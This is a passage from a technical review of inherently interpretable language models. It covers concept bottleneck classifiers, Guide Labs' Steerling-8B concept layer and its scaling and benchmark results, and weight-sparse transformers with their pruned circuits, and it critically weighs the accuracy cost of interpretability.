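A classifier that decides through named concepts can outperform an opaque one partly because concept labels are extra training data. In Tan and colleagues' study, an older recurrent network predicted star ratings with 40.6% accuracy on its own and 56.5% with a bottleneck trained on the four human-labelled concepts. They conclude that the trade-off is not inevitable. However, the opaque network never received those labels, and it might have improved as much if it had learned to predict the concepts as a side task. The three transformers, which already had extensive pretraining, all lost accuracy with the bottleneck, by 0.4 to 2.7 points.

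A concept-based classifier can also come out ahead because the baseline is weak. ECO-Concept scored 69.7% on CEBaB, 1.5 points above the RoBERTa baseline in the same study, but Tan and colleagues obtained 71.4% with RoBERTa on that dataset. The two studies may have prepared the data differently.

CB-LLM closed its gap with RoBERTa through a correction step that uses the correct label. Without this step, it was 4.5 to 5 points below RoBERTa on three datasets and 0.9 points below on the fourth, DBpedia, where RoBERTa is 99.2% accurate. ChatGPT proposes concepts separately for each label, so every concept belongs to one label. Before training the concept layer, the method sets a concept's score to zero for any text that has a different label. If "friendly staff" belongs to the positive label, for example, its score becomes zero for the running example, which is negative, although the staff were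 kind. To reproduce such scores on new reviews, the concept layer has to learn to predict the label, and "friendly staff" comes to mean something like "friendly staff in a review that is positive overall". The step may do less harm for news topics, because an article about business seldom contains much about sport.

ECO-Concept's scores are even less constrained, because the concepts are named only after the model learns them. By its developers' measure, 60% to 85% of the concepts had a clear meaning, depending on the dataset. On IMDB, seven of the 20 concepts had no clear meaning, but the linear layer can use all 20, and a single concept's score would be enough to separate positive reviews from negative ones.

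Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, found an extreme case of this problem in image classifiers. In several recent designs, one linear layer $W_c$ turns the embedding $e(x)$ into concept scores and a second, $W_f$, turns the scores into labels. Two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one:

$$W_f\,W_c\,e(x)=W\,e(x)$$

If there are at least as many concepts as labels, the two layers can therefore compute anything an ordinary linear classifier could from the embedding, whatever the concepts are called. Models of this kind were more than 85% accurate at classifying 100 types of image when the "concepts" were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. To address this, Tapli and colleagues add a non-linear step before the concept scores. CB-LLM and Tan and colleagues' model already apply a non-linear function to their scores, so the equation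 does not hold exactly for them. Replacing the concept names with nonsense would still be a useful check on any text classifier of this kind. If its accuracy stayed the same, the names would not explain its performance.

### How many concepts are enough

Bhan and colleagues use a residual to test whether a list of concepts is complete. They train the model with and without a residual, and stop adding concepts once the version without it performs 95% as well as the version with it. They then remove the residual, so the final model is a hard bottleneck. The threshold is lenient. If the version with a residual is 91% accurate, the final model could lose 4.5 points and still pass. But on AG News, the final model was only 0.4 points less accurate than the opaque BERT classifier. It used 12 concepts, while the two earlier designs in the comparison used 41.

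On Medical Abstracts, the bottleneck model trailed the opaque model by six points with BERT but only 2.6 with DeBERTa, a larger transformer. The two opaque models were almost equally accurate (62.7% and 62.6%), so the larger network improved only the bottleneck model. This is limited evidence that stronger models can narrow the gap, at least on a task where the opaque model has stopped improving.

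A list of concepts that is nearly complete by this test can still lead to odd explanations. In one of Bhan and colleagues' examples, replacing the word "stock" with "man" changed an article's label from business to sport. The concept behind the prediction changed from "Financial terms related to money" to "Acronyms/initials", which gives little reason to expect sport.

*CBM-Bench* (2026) measures completeness differently. It removes the concepts one at a time in ranked order and records how fast performance falls, then starts from an empty bottleneck and adds them back. Steep curves mean that a few concepts hold most of the evidence. *AnyBottle* (2026) reports a similar measure for text. For AG News, it selected about 94 concepts from features that a separate network had extracted from inside Google's Gemma-2-2B. The resulting classifier was 90.4% accurate, 0.2 points below the opaque model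 it imitated, but it needed 63 concepts to reach 90% of that accuracy. A user would therefore have to consider far more concepts than with CT-CBM for about the same accuracy.

*AnyBottle* also matched a second opaque model on AG News with 30 concepts, but both were only about 70% accurate. A linear classifier with thousands of features reached 88.3%, so a concept-based classifier can match an opaque model simply because the opaque model is weak.

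The best list of concepts may also depend on the context. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) notes that useful concepts in text often combine and are hard to list in advance. Its design extracts concepts at several transformer layers instead of only the last.

### Correcting concepts by hand

Tan and colleagues tested corrections like the one to the food score above. Accuracy on restaurant reviews rose substantially as they replaced more of the model's concept scores with the correct ones. Random changes lowered accuracy, but changing two concepts wrongly did little harm. In one example, a customer praised a bakery but warned of a huge queue at lunchtime. The model did not detect the complaint about the queue and predicted five stars. Setting "waiting time" to negative changed the prediction to the correct four stars.

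Correcting concept scores can improve accuracy only modestly. In Bhan and colleagues' tests, corrections raised it from 90.6% to 91.8% on AG News and from 92.7% to 94.0% on film genres. They can't fix errors that come from a missing concept or from the linear layer. They also require somebody to read the text, which a classifier that handles 100,000 reviews a month is meant to make unnecessary.

Deleting a concept is a single edit that applies to every text. Sun and colleagues removed "Overpriced" from CB-LLM's Yelp classifier because what counts as expensive varies between people and places. This changed 2,726 predictions from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of those reviews complained about high prices. It may have misjudged the other 21%, or the "Overpriced" score may have responded to other complaints too.

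### Turning clinical notes into questions and answers

In medicine, *ClinStructor* (2025), from the team that developed the additive model CALM, replaces each hospital admission note with 50 questions and answers. Karthikeyan K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson first had a large language model suggest 20 questions for each of 1,000 notes, such as the patient's age or current medications. They grouped the duplicates, kept the 50 most important questions and had the same model answer them for every patient. A smaller language model then predicted from the answers whether the patient would die.

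The best result with medical versions of Meta's Llama was an AUC of 0.860 from the answers and 0.889 from the full notes. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the AUCs were 0.869 and 0.882. Across eight models, the gap ranged from 0.013 to 0.043 and was largest for the two smallest models. Each comparison used the same model for both inputs, so the gap reflects only the information lost in converting notes to answers. The loss is small considering that 40% to 50% of the answers were "N/A", meaning that the question did not apply or the note did not answer it.

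A hospital can inspect the questions and remove some, such as those about race or occupation. But the final predictor is still an opaque language model that takes all the answers together as input. Karthikeyan K and colleagues acknowledge that a user can tell which information the system used but not how each answer affected the prediction. ClinStructor is therefore less interpretable than a concept bottleneck with a linear layer, and its small performance gap doesn't show how well such a bottleneck would perform. CALM addresses this weakness by adding up separate contributions.

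### When a language model labels the concepts

Human concept labels are expensive, so most of these designs rely on a language model to propose the concepts, label them or both. This moves part of the opacity from the classifier to the language model. A user of Ludan and colleagues' system can see that GPT-4 scored the food at −1, but not how it reached that score. *Concept Layers* (2025) criticises that system for depending entirely on GPT-4 to define and label its concepts. GPT-4 also has to score every new text, so every prediction depends on it. Tan and colleagues' model and CB-LLM need the outside model only for training, but they learn its mistakes.

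The accuracy of the labels varies by concept. Tan and colleagues had ChatGPT label each concept as positive, negative or unknown. Its labels matched human labels 69% to 79% of the time for the restaurant concepts and 60.5% to 73% of the time for the film concepts. Ludan and colleagues gave GPT-4 detailed definitions and compared its labels with those of crowd workers. For the median concept, GPT-4 and the workers agreed 89% of the time on restaurant reviews but only 55% on fake news. For "Fact Checking", one of the fake-news concepts, GPT-4 generated text claiming that it could verify articles, although it had no access to outside sources.

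These tests used models from 2023. Newer models probably match human judgments about food or service more often, but a better model will not help as much with "Fact Checking" if it has only the article.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, examined image classifiers whose concept labels came from models trained on images and text. These labels could differ considerably from those of experts, even when experts had written the concept descriptions. Many classifiers also predicted the right class from poor concepts, so task accuracy was not a reliable sign of good concepts. Bhan and colleagues' results suggest the same for text. In classifying film genres, CB-LLM was 91.4% accurate, close to BERT's 91.7%, but its concept scores had an F1 of only 29.8%. This F1 calls for caution because the comparison labels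 came from another language model, Gemma-2-9B, and Bhan and colleagues had to convert CB-LLM's continuous scores into yes-or-no answers.

Several designs try to limit the damage from bad labels. Tan and colleagues blend pairs of training examples so the network learns from mixtures of human and ChatGPT labels. When they added ChatGPT's labels for restaurant reviews without blending, RoBERTa's bottleneck predicted star ratings with 69.9% accuracy. Blending raised this to 72.9%, just below the opaque model's 73.1%. Bhan and colleagues favour concepts that are easy to detect in the classifier's embeddings. Without this preference, the F1 of their film-genre concepts fell from 84.5% to 76.4%.

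ECO-Concept adds an automatic check during training. One language model describes a concept from examples, and another uses the description to highlight matching words in new texts. If the highlights differ from the words that activate the concept, training adjusts the concept. This makes concepts easier to describe, but the check again relies on a language model. In *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification*, Zheng, Liu and Chen (2026) predict directly from the similarity between texts and concepts instead of training a separate model to imitate concept labels. The meaning of a score then depends on the model that measures the similarity.

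The strongest reply is that anyone can check a named concept, such as whether a review complains about the food, but nobody can check a single number in an embedding. Ludan and colleagues' system makes checking easier by requiring GPT-4 to quote the words that support each answer. Checking 50 texts for each of 30 concepts would take 1,500 judgements, far fewer than labelling a whole training set. The researchers discovered the problem with "Fact Checking" through a comparison of this kind.

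## Training language models with a concept layer, from small runs to eight billion parameters

A classifier assigns one of a few labels, while a language model selects each token from thousands of candidates. Scores for food, service and price may be enough to label a review, but they don't determine how "The food was cold but the staff were" continues, because "kind", "friendly" and "lovely" all fit the same scores. The scores also contain no information about grammar, spelling or names.

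The limited information in a list of concepts therefore hurts language models more. Suppose the named concepts narrow the next token to 200 equally likely candidates, while the full context narrows it to 20. The concept model then has ten times the perplexity, and its loss is higher by $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. A list that covered everything a writer needs would be too long to read, so developers add an unnamed residual channel. This raises the question of how much each prediction depends on that channel.

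### Keeping the concepts out of the unnamed channel

Besides their CB-LLM classifiers, Sun and colleagues built a version that generates text. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 8B separately on four labelled datasets, using the labels as concepts. The model for AG News has only four concepts: world, sport, business and technology news. Each model also has a layer of unnamed units, and a linear output layer computes the token scores from these units and the concept scores.

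The unnamed units could easily learn the topic too, which would make the concept scores irrelevant. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues train a small classifier to predict the concept from the unnamed units, while training those units to make its predictions uniform, at 25% for each news topic. If this works, the output layer has to get the topic from the named scores.

They tested this by setting one concept's score to 100 and the others to zero, then letting the model write. On AG News, 85% of the texts were on the chosen topic, compared with 52% without the extra training. On DBpedia, which has 14 concepts, the figures were 76% and 21%.

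Sun and colleagues also say that the model matches an ordinary fine-tuned Llama 3, but their evidence is weaker. They used the original Llama 3 to compute the perplexity of the generated texts. The concept model's texts scored worse on three of the four datasets, for example 13.0 against 6.6 on Yelp, and slightly better on DBpedia. They consider such differences unimportant because text that lacks fluency can score around 500. But this measures how predictable the model's own writing is, so dull or repetitive text can score well. It doesn't measure how well the model predicts text that people wrote, so it can't establish the performance gap.

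### Labelling a trillion tokens with concepts

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models, trained a much larger model, Steerling-8B, from scratch with eight billion parameters and 33,732 named concepts. It described the model in August 2026 in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The company also offers Steerling through its product Clarity, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

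No existing list of concepts was large enough, so Guide Labs made one in three steps:

1. Mistral Small 3.1, an open-weight language model, read 44 million short passages and gave each about 10 to 15 tags, such as "video-games" or "fishing-techniques".
2. An algorithm sorted the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters. Guide Labs discarded the incoherent ones, had Mistral name the rest and merged near-duplicates.
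3. A smaller model learned to assign the resulting concepts, along with some labels for things like tone, and then labelled all 11 billion passages in the training text.

The labels are rough. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means "moderately present", Mistral gave the smaller model's labels an average of 2.94 for how well they fitted new passages. Human raters gave scores about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's on small samples from the first two steps, and in a separate study people mostly found the concept names fitting.

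Each label also applies to a whole passage, typically around 150 tokens of web text, without showing which words express the concept. During training, Steerling gives every token $t$ a probability $k_t$ for each concept, and combines these into the probability that the concept occurs at least once in the passage:

$$k^{\text{passage}}=1-\prod_t(1-k_t)$$

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give $1-0.9\times0.8\times0.5=0.64$. Training compares this number with the label. The model can match a positive label by detecting the concept at a single token.

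### How the concept layer splits each score

Steerling is a diffusion language model, trained to fill in masked tokens. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens, and can fill in the tokens within a block in any order. Most language models are autoregressive: they predict each token from the ones before it. Guide Labs chose diffusion partly for interpretability. Because Steerling was trained on text with missing words, masking a word is a fair test of how much that word contributed to a prediction.

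For each position, the transformer produces a hidden state $h$, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model passes $h$ straight to the output layer. Steerling first splits it into three parts:

$$h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon,\qquad \hat k=\sum_i k_iK_i,\qquad \hat u=\sum_j u_jU_j$$

Here $k_i$ is the score of named concept $i$, and $K_i$ is a learned list of numbers that represents the concept. The second part, $\hat u$, works in the same way but uses 101,196 "unknown" concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. Since the output layer is linear, the score of each possible token $y$ splits into the same three parts:

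$$\text{score}(y)=w_y\cdot\hat k+w_y\cdot\hat u+w_y\cdot\varepsilon$$

where $w_y$ is the output layer's list of weights for that token, and each dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results. Suppose "cold" has a score of 7.0 after "The food was". The named concepts might contribute 1.2 of this, including 0.9 from a concept for restaurant complaints, while the unknown concepts contribute 5.0 and the residual 0.8.

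The three parts always add up to exactly $h$ because $\varepsilon$ is the remainder, and the output layer receives the same hidden state as it would in an ordinary model. This exactness alone is little evidence of interpretability, since anyone could divide an opaque model's hidden state along arbitrary directions and get an equally exact sum.

Steerling's training can make its split informative. One loss trains the named scores to match the labels. Two others train the unknown concepts to capture what the named ones miss and to overlap with them as little as possible. Training also randomly switches off parts of the residual, so that the model learns not to depend on it, and often replaces the named scores with the correct labels to limit leakage. Even so, the unknown concepts and the residual are both unnamed, so Steerling has two channels that can carry information the named concepts do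 not.

### Loss with and without the concept layer

To measure how much the concept layer costs, Guide Labs trained autoregressive and diffusion models with and without it, using the same data and training settings. The models ranged from about 10 million to 5 billion parameters, not counting the concept layer. For each of several compute budgets, the team trained models of different sizes and estimated the lowest achievable loss $L^*$. It then fitted a curve to show how this loss changes with compute $C$:

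$$L^*(C)=a\,C^{\alpha}$$

A more negative exponent $\alpha$ means the loss falls faster. A second exponent describes how quickly the best model size grows with compute, and a separate fit estimates the loss that would remain with unlimited data and parameters. Brackets show 90% intervals.

| Model | Loss exponent | Size exponent | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
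| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 0.621 (0.580 to 0.698) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 0.632 (0.541 to 0.707) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 0.686 or 0.503 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives two conflicting size exponents for the diffusion model with concepts, so it is unclear whether the concept layer raised or lowered that exponent.

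Guide Labs concludes that the concept layer adds "a small, fixed" offset to the loss and that this penalty does not grow with scale. The loss exponents favour the models with concepts. With ten times the compute, loss falls by about 15% in both types of model with concepts, compared with 13% in the ordinary autoregressive models and 11% in the ordinary diffusion models.

But the concept models' loss probably falls more steeply because the concept layer takes up a smaller share of the larger models. All the concept models use the same long list of concepts, so the layer makes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest, compared with about 4% in Steerling-8B. Guide Labs itself warns that this raises the loss of the smallest models and makes the slope look too steep. Taken literally, the fits would mean that the concept models eventually overtake the ordinary ones. The estimates of remaining loss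 have the same problem. For autoregressive models, the remaining loss should reflect how unpredictable the text is, so a concept layer should not lower it from 1.86 to 1.19.

The evidence also covers a narrower range than the paper's "three orders of magnitude of compute" suggests. The ordinary models used between $6\times10^{18}$ and $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, and the concept models used between $10^{19}$ and about $3\times10^{20}$, so the two ranges overlap by only a factor of ten. Steerling-8B used $7.6\times10^{22}$ operations, about 250 times as many as the largest of these runs, but Guide Labs did not train an ordinary model to match it.

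The difference in loss at equal compute would measure the performance gap most directly, but the paper only plots the losses and does not give this difference as a number. The exponents show only how the gap changed. Over the tenfold range that the models share, the concept models' loss fell relative to that of the ordinary models by about 2% for autoregressive models and 4% for diffusion models. If the concept models still had higher loss at the top of the range, their loss must have been higher by at least that much at the bottom. At a loss of 3.0, a 2% difference is 0.06, which raises perplexity by about 6%.

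Guide Labs also used the small runs to predict Steerling-8B's loss. The best fit predicted 2.61 and the actual loss was 2.72, so the model's perplexity was about 12% higher than predicted. A simple power law did worse, predicting 2.25. This is useful evidence that developers can plan large concept models from small ones, but it doesn't show how well an ordinary model would have done with the same compute. The 2.72 also can't be compared with the loss of an autoregressive model, because for diffusion models the figure is an estimate of an upper bound, and different ways of estimating it can differ by as much as 1.0.

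### Four measures of interpretability

Guide Labs tracked interpretability with four measures, all of which improved with compute in the small runs:

- Concept loss measures how far the predicted concepts are from the labels, and lower is better.
- Independence loss measures the overlap between the named and unknown concepts, and lower is better.
- Concept contribution is the share of a token's score that comes from the named and unknown concepts together, ignoring plus and minus signs.
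- Concept alignment is a rating from 1 to 5, which Mistral gives for how well the tokens that a concept promotes match its name.

The table gives the values for Steerling-8B after its main training, after a second phase called mid-training, and after further training to follow instructions.

| Measure | Main training | Mid-training | Instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
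| Independence loss | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Concept alignment | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

Steerling's low concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that it detects the right concepts, because the loss is an average over 33,732 concepts and almost all of them are absent from any given passage. In Guide Labs' tests, the labelling model assigned about eight concepts to each passage. At that rate, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have a concept loss of about 0.0023.

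The concept contribution has a different weakness, which is that it counts the unknown concepts even though they have no labels. In the invented example above, the concept contribution for "cold" would be $(1.2+5.0)/7.0$, or 89%, but the named concepts would account for only 17% of the score. The measure can't distinguish this case from one in which the named concepts account for most of the score. An outside audit by Barbiero and colleagues doesn't resolve this either, because it left the unknown concepts out of the calculation.

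Concept alignment is more informative because no part of the main training directly optimised concepts to promote particular tokens. A rating of 3.77 lies between "partially" and "mostly" representing the named concept. However, the Mistral model that gave the ratings had also named the concepts, so the ratings may be biased towards its own names.

The small runs also suggest that developers can't improve everything at once with a fixed budget. Larger models had lower concept and independence losses, while training on more text mainly improved alignment. For the 8B model, a fit based on compute alone predicted an independence loss of 2.16, while a second fit that considered model size and training text separately predicted 0.62. The mid-trained model's actual loss was about 1.55, better than the first prediction but much worse than the second.

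### Benchmark scores against ordinary models

Guide Labs compared Steerling-8B with six open-weight models of similar size, which it says took about 2 to 16 times as much compute to train. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and GSM8K (school maths problems), then the average scores on seven benchmarks before instruction training and on six after it.

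| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, Steerling's average was about 11%, or six percentage points, below the mean of the other models. It beat LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek only because of GSM8K, and Guide Labs had added mathematical text in mid-training to improve this kind of score. Without GSM8K, Steerling's average would be 52.9, compared with 54.0 for LLaMA 2 and 54.6 for DeepSeek.

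The gap was larger after instruction training. Steerling's average of 33.6 was 26% below the mean of the five models in that comparison. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* still describes the result as competitive for the amount of compute.

These scores don't show how much the concept layer lowers performance, because the models also differ in compute, training data and design. LLaDA is the closest to Steerling in design, since it is also a diffusion model but has no concept layer. It scored ten points higher than Steerling before instruction training, but some or all of that lead may come from its larger training budget. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so a user who chose Steerling in late 2026 would give up more performance than the table shows.

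### What went wrong in training, and what Guide Labs repaired

The clearest evidence of a trade-off comes from a smaller test in which Guide Labs trained two models of about 1.5 billion parameters with the same data and settings, but removed the residual from one. That model had to build its predictions entirely from named and unknown concepts, so its concept contribution was 100%. Its loss stayed well above the other model's throughout training, and its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Random guessing gives 25%. The gap remained even though the model still had a large channel of unknown concepts. Guide Labs judged the drop in performance too large and kept the residual.

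Other small tests involved milder compromises. Compressing the numbers that represent the unknown concepts made them about 15 times smaller and left capability unchanged, but it lowered the concept contribution from about 0.90 to 0.80. Gradually withdrawing the correct concept labels during training did not affect capability either, but alignment levelled off near 2.6 instead of reaching 3.7. Guide Labs therefore kept supplying the correct labels half the time in the main training.

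Several problems appeared only in the full run. Training masked a growing share of the text, eventually about 80% of the tokens, and the MMLU score fell by roughly a quarter from its peak. This problem is not directly related to concepts, though Guide Labs had chosen diffusion partly for interpretability. In the final third of the run, the independence loss rose sharply to about 2.7, which means the named and unknown concepts had begun to carry overlapping information. Guide Labs attributes this to the heavy masking combined with the model's greater reliance on its own concept predictions.

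A late version of the model also did not respond reliably to steering. To steer Steerling towards a concept, a user adds the concept's direction to the hidden states in the layers before the concept layer. Guide Labs tried this with 72 random concepts and had Mistral rate the resulting texts from 0 to 2 on how strongly the concept was present and, separately, on quality. Guide Labs compared steering with describing the concept in the prompt.

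| Method | Concept present | Text quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Prompting | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering after main training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After main training, steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting but produced worse text. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the model was steered. This is probably because training had never included such changes to the model's hidden states.

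Mid-training on another 150 billion tokens addressed these problems. Guide Labs returned to a balanced range of masking and added more code and mathematics. MMLU rose from 29.8% to 46.4% and GSM8K from 14.0% to 44.4%. A revised penalty reduced the independence loss to 1.546. The model also began to use only its 32 strongest named concepts and 128 strongest unknown ones at each position. This shortens explanations, but 160 concepts are still far too many to read for every token.

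To improve steering, Guide Labs added four short phases that trained the model to respond when a concept's direction appeared in its hidden states. In a smaller trial, these phases raised the harmonic mean from 1.09 to 1.19 and hardly changed the benchmark scores. The final mid-trained model reached 1.15, about the same as the earlier result for prompting. Instruction training then undid the repair to the independence loss, raising it to 2.863, higher than at any point in the main training.

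### A controlled comparison on children's stories

Steerling-8B has no comparable model without a concept layer, but Barbiero and colleagues trained small models that can be compared directly. They used text based on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. Guide Labs' labelling method supplied 623 concepts. The two teams are not fully independent, since the Steerling paper thanks Barbiero for feedback.

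All the models used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. One was opaque and another was a pure concept bottleneck. A third had an unrestricted residual, a fourth imitated Steerling, and a fifth had a residual designed to meet the isolation and consistency conditions.

The pure bottleneck had more than ten times the perplexity of the opaque model, even on such simple text. Residuals closed most of this gap, bringing the unrestricted and Steerling-like models "within a small factor" of the opaque model. The model with the isolated residual did best among the interpretable ones. When Barbiero and colleagues switched that residual off, perplexity returned to roughly the level of the pure bottleneck, so the residual was responsible for most of the model's fluency.

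The abstract of their paper goes further, saying that such models "match the performance of equivalent opaque" language models. This overstates the result, because closing most of a tenfold gap can still leave a large difference. For example, a model with 1.5 times the perplexity of another has a loss 0.41 higher, almost four times the error in Guide Labs' prediction for Steerling-8B. The models' small size also explains the remaining gap less convincingly here than in Guide Labs' runs, because a layer for 623 concepts needs far fewer parameters than one for 33,732.

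Adding a residual did not make the models worse at detecting concepts, but it reduced the concepts' effect on the output. Barbiero and colleagues changed concept scores by hand and measured the average effect on next-token probabilities. With the unrestricted residual, the effect was about a third of that in the pure bottleneck. With the isolated residual, it was about two-thirds, whether the residual was on or off.

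The Steerling-like model had the weakest average effect, but the comparison is not quite fair. Barbiero and colleagues had to change its concepts by adding directions in early layers, so later layers could dampen the change before it reached the output. In a second test, they suppressed or promoted groups of related concepts and measured the probability of the words associated with them. The Steerling-like model showed the sharpest contrast. Suppressing a group brought the probability of its words close to zero, while promoting it raised the probability to about the same level as in the pure bottleneck.

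## Training language models with sparse weights or additive parts

The developer of a language model with a concept layer must name the concepts before training, and unnamed channels still supply much of each prediction. Other designs need no named concepts. They restrict how the model's parts can combine, and people then try to work out what each part does.

### Forcing most weights to zero

A neuron in a transformer multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes on the result. In an ordinary "dense" model, almost every weight is non-zero, so a neuron draws on hundreds or thousands of inputs and often responds to several unrelated things. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models in which each neuron has only a few connections. This makes a model less likely to spread one concept over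 many neurons.

The team trained GPT-2-style models on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share of non-zero weights fell gradually over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

To find out which parts of a model perform a particular task, the team pruned it in four steps:

1. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens. In one, a piece of quoted text in the code opens with a single or a double quotation mark, and the model has to close it with the same kind.
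2. They gave every node a switch. A node is a neuron or one of the channels through which the layers exchange information. Switching a node off fixes it at its average value, so it no longer responds to the input.
3. An optimizer adjusted the switches to minimize $\text{task loss}+\lambda\times(\text{number of nodes left on})$, where $\lambda$ sets the price of a node.
4. They kept the smallest set of nodes that reached a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

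The remaining nodes and the non-zero weights between them, known as edges, form the circuit for that task. The team measures interpretability by the geometric mean of the number of edges across the 20 tasks, which a single large circuit affects less than it would the ordinary mean. For circuits of 10, 100 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100 and the ordinary mean is 370. The team reasons that if a model is easy to untangle, a simple behaviour should need only a small part of it, which a person can check edge by edge.

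In a comparison of a sparse and a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given task loss. Switching off only the circuit for a task severely damaged performance on that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine edges. In the first layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

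Another circuit decides whether to close one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The team therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

### How sparsity and width move the frontier

With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but raises the loss on ordinary code, which moves the model along the Pareto frontier. Widening the layers while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improves both circuit size and loss, which moves the frontier outward. The wider model spreads the same number of connections over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer connections and there are more possible ways to arrange them.

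This frontier leaves out compute, which is the main drawback of training with sparse weights. Training still calculates an update for every weight, including the zeros, so a wider model takes more compute to train even if it has no more non-zero weights. Current chips also process scattered non-zero weights inefficiently. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks of numbers but only about 60 trillion on everything else.

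Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability. Guide Labs' ordinary autoregressive models, whose loss fell by about 13% with each tenfold increase in compute, give a rough idea of how much this matters. If that rate applied here, a sparse model trained with the same compute as the dense model would have a loss at least 30% higher. The 16-fold reduction in circuit size therefore takes much more compute, even though the comparison shows no gap in loss.

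Scale is the other limit. The team struggled to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, whereas Steerling-8B has eight billion parameters. More training text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. The team does not expect weight-sparse models to match the capability of the best dense ones. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team calls having to train special models "a downside of our approach", which the team accepts because it makes the circuits clean.

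They therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with small translation layers, called bridges, that convert its internal values into those of the dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. This approach avoids any loss of performance, but the sparse model is then a post-hoc explanation, and its value depends on how well the two models correspond.

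### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with small models trained on simple stories. On two tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense one. On a third, distinguishing questions from statements, the advantage was smaller, and one of the three sparse models showed no advantage.

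Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when rita went to the woods", the circuit had to produce "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, although the model had never learned such a rule. The sensible version of the task, choosing "she" or "he", took about 10 nodes. Pruning can therefore build a behaviour from parts that the model uses for something else.

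A second test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the pronoun refers to the first person named. Drori pruned the model on sentences with one male and one female name, where choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name also gives the right answer. Many of the resulting circuits used this shortcut and failed when both names had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of these same-gender sentences, so it must have worked differently.

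Drori's criticism concerns the pruning method, not sparse training, but it still weakens circuit size as a measure of interpretability, because searching for the smallest circuit favors shortcuts. Drori also set pruned nodes to zero, while the OpenAI team set them to average values. Zeros usually gave smaller circuits, but Drori suspects that averages would have given more faithful ones, with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task.

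### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) ask whether a short rule can describe when a single weight matters, across the kind of text the model was trained on rather than on a chosen task.

For each weight, they set it to zero and record where the model's predictions change most. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, reads those passages and writes up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*". To test a rule $f$, they remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies and calculate how much of the damage this repairs:

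$$\text{recovery}(f)=1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0}$$

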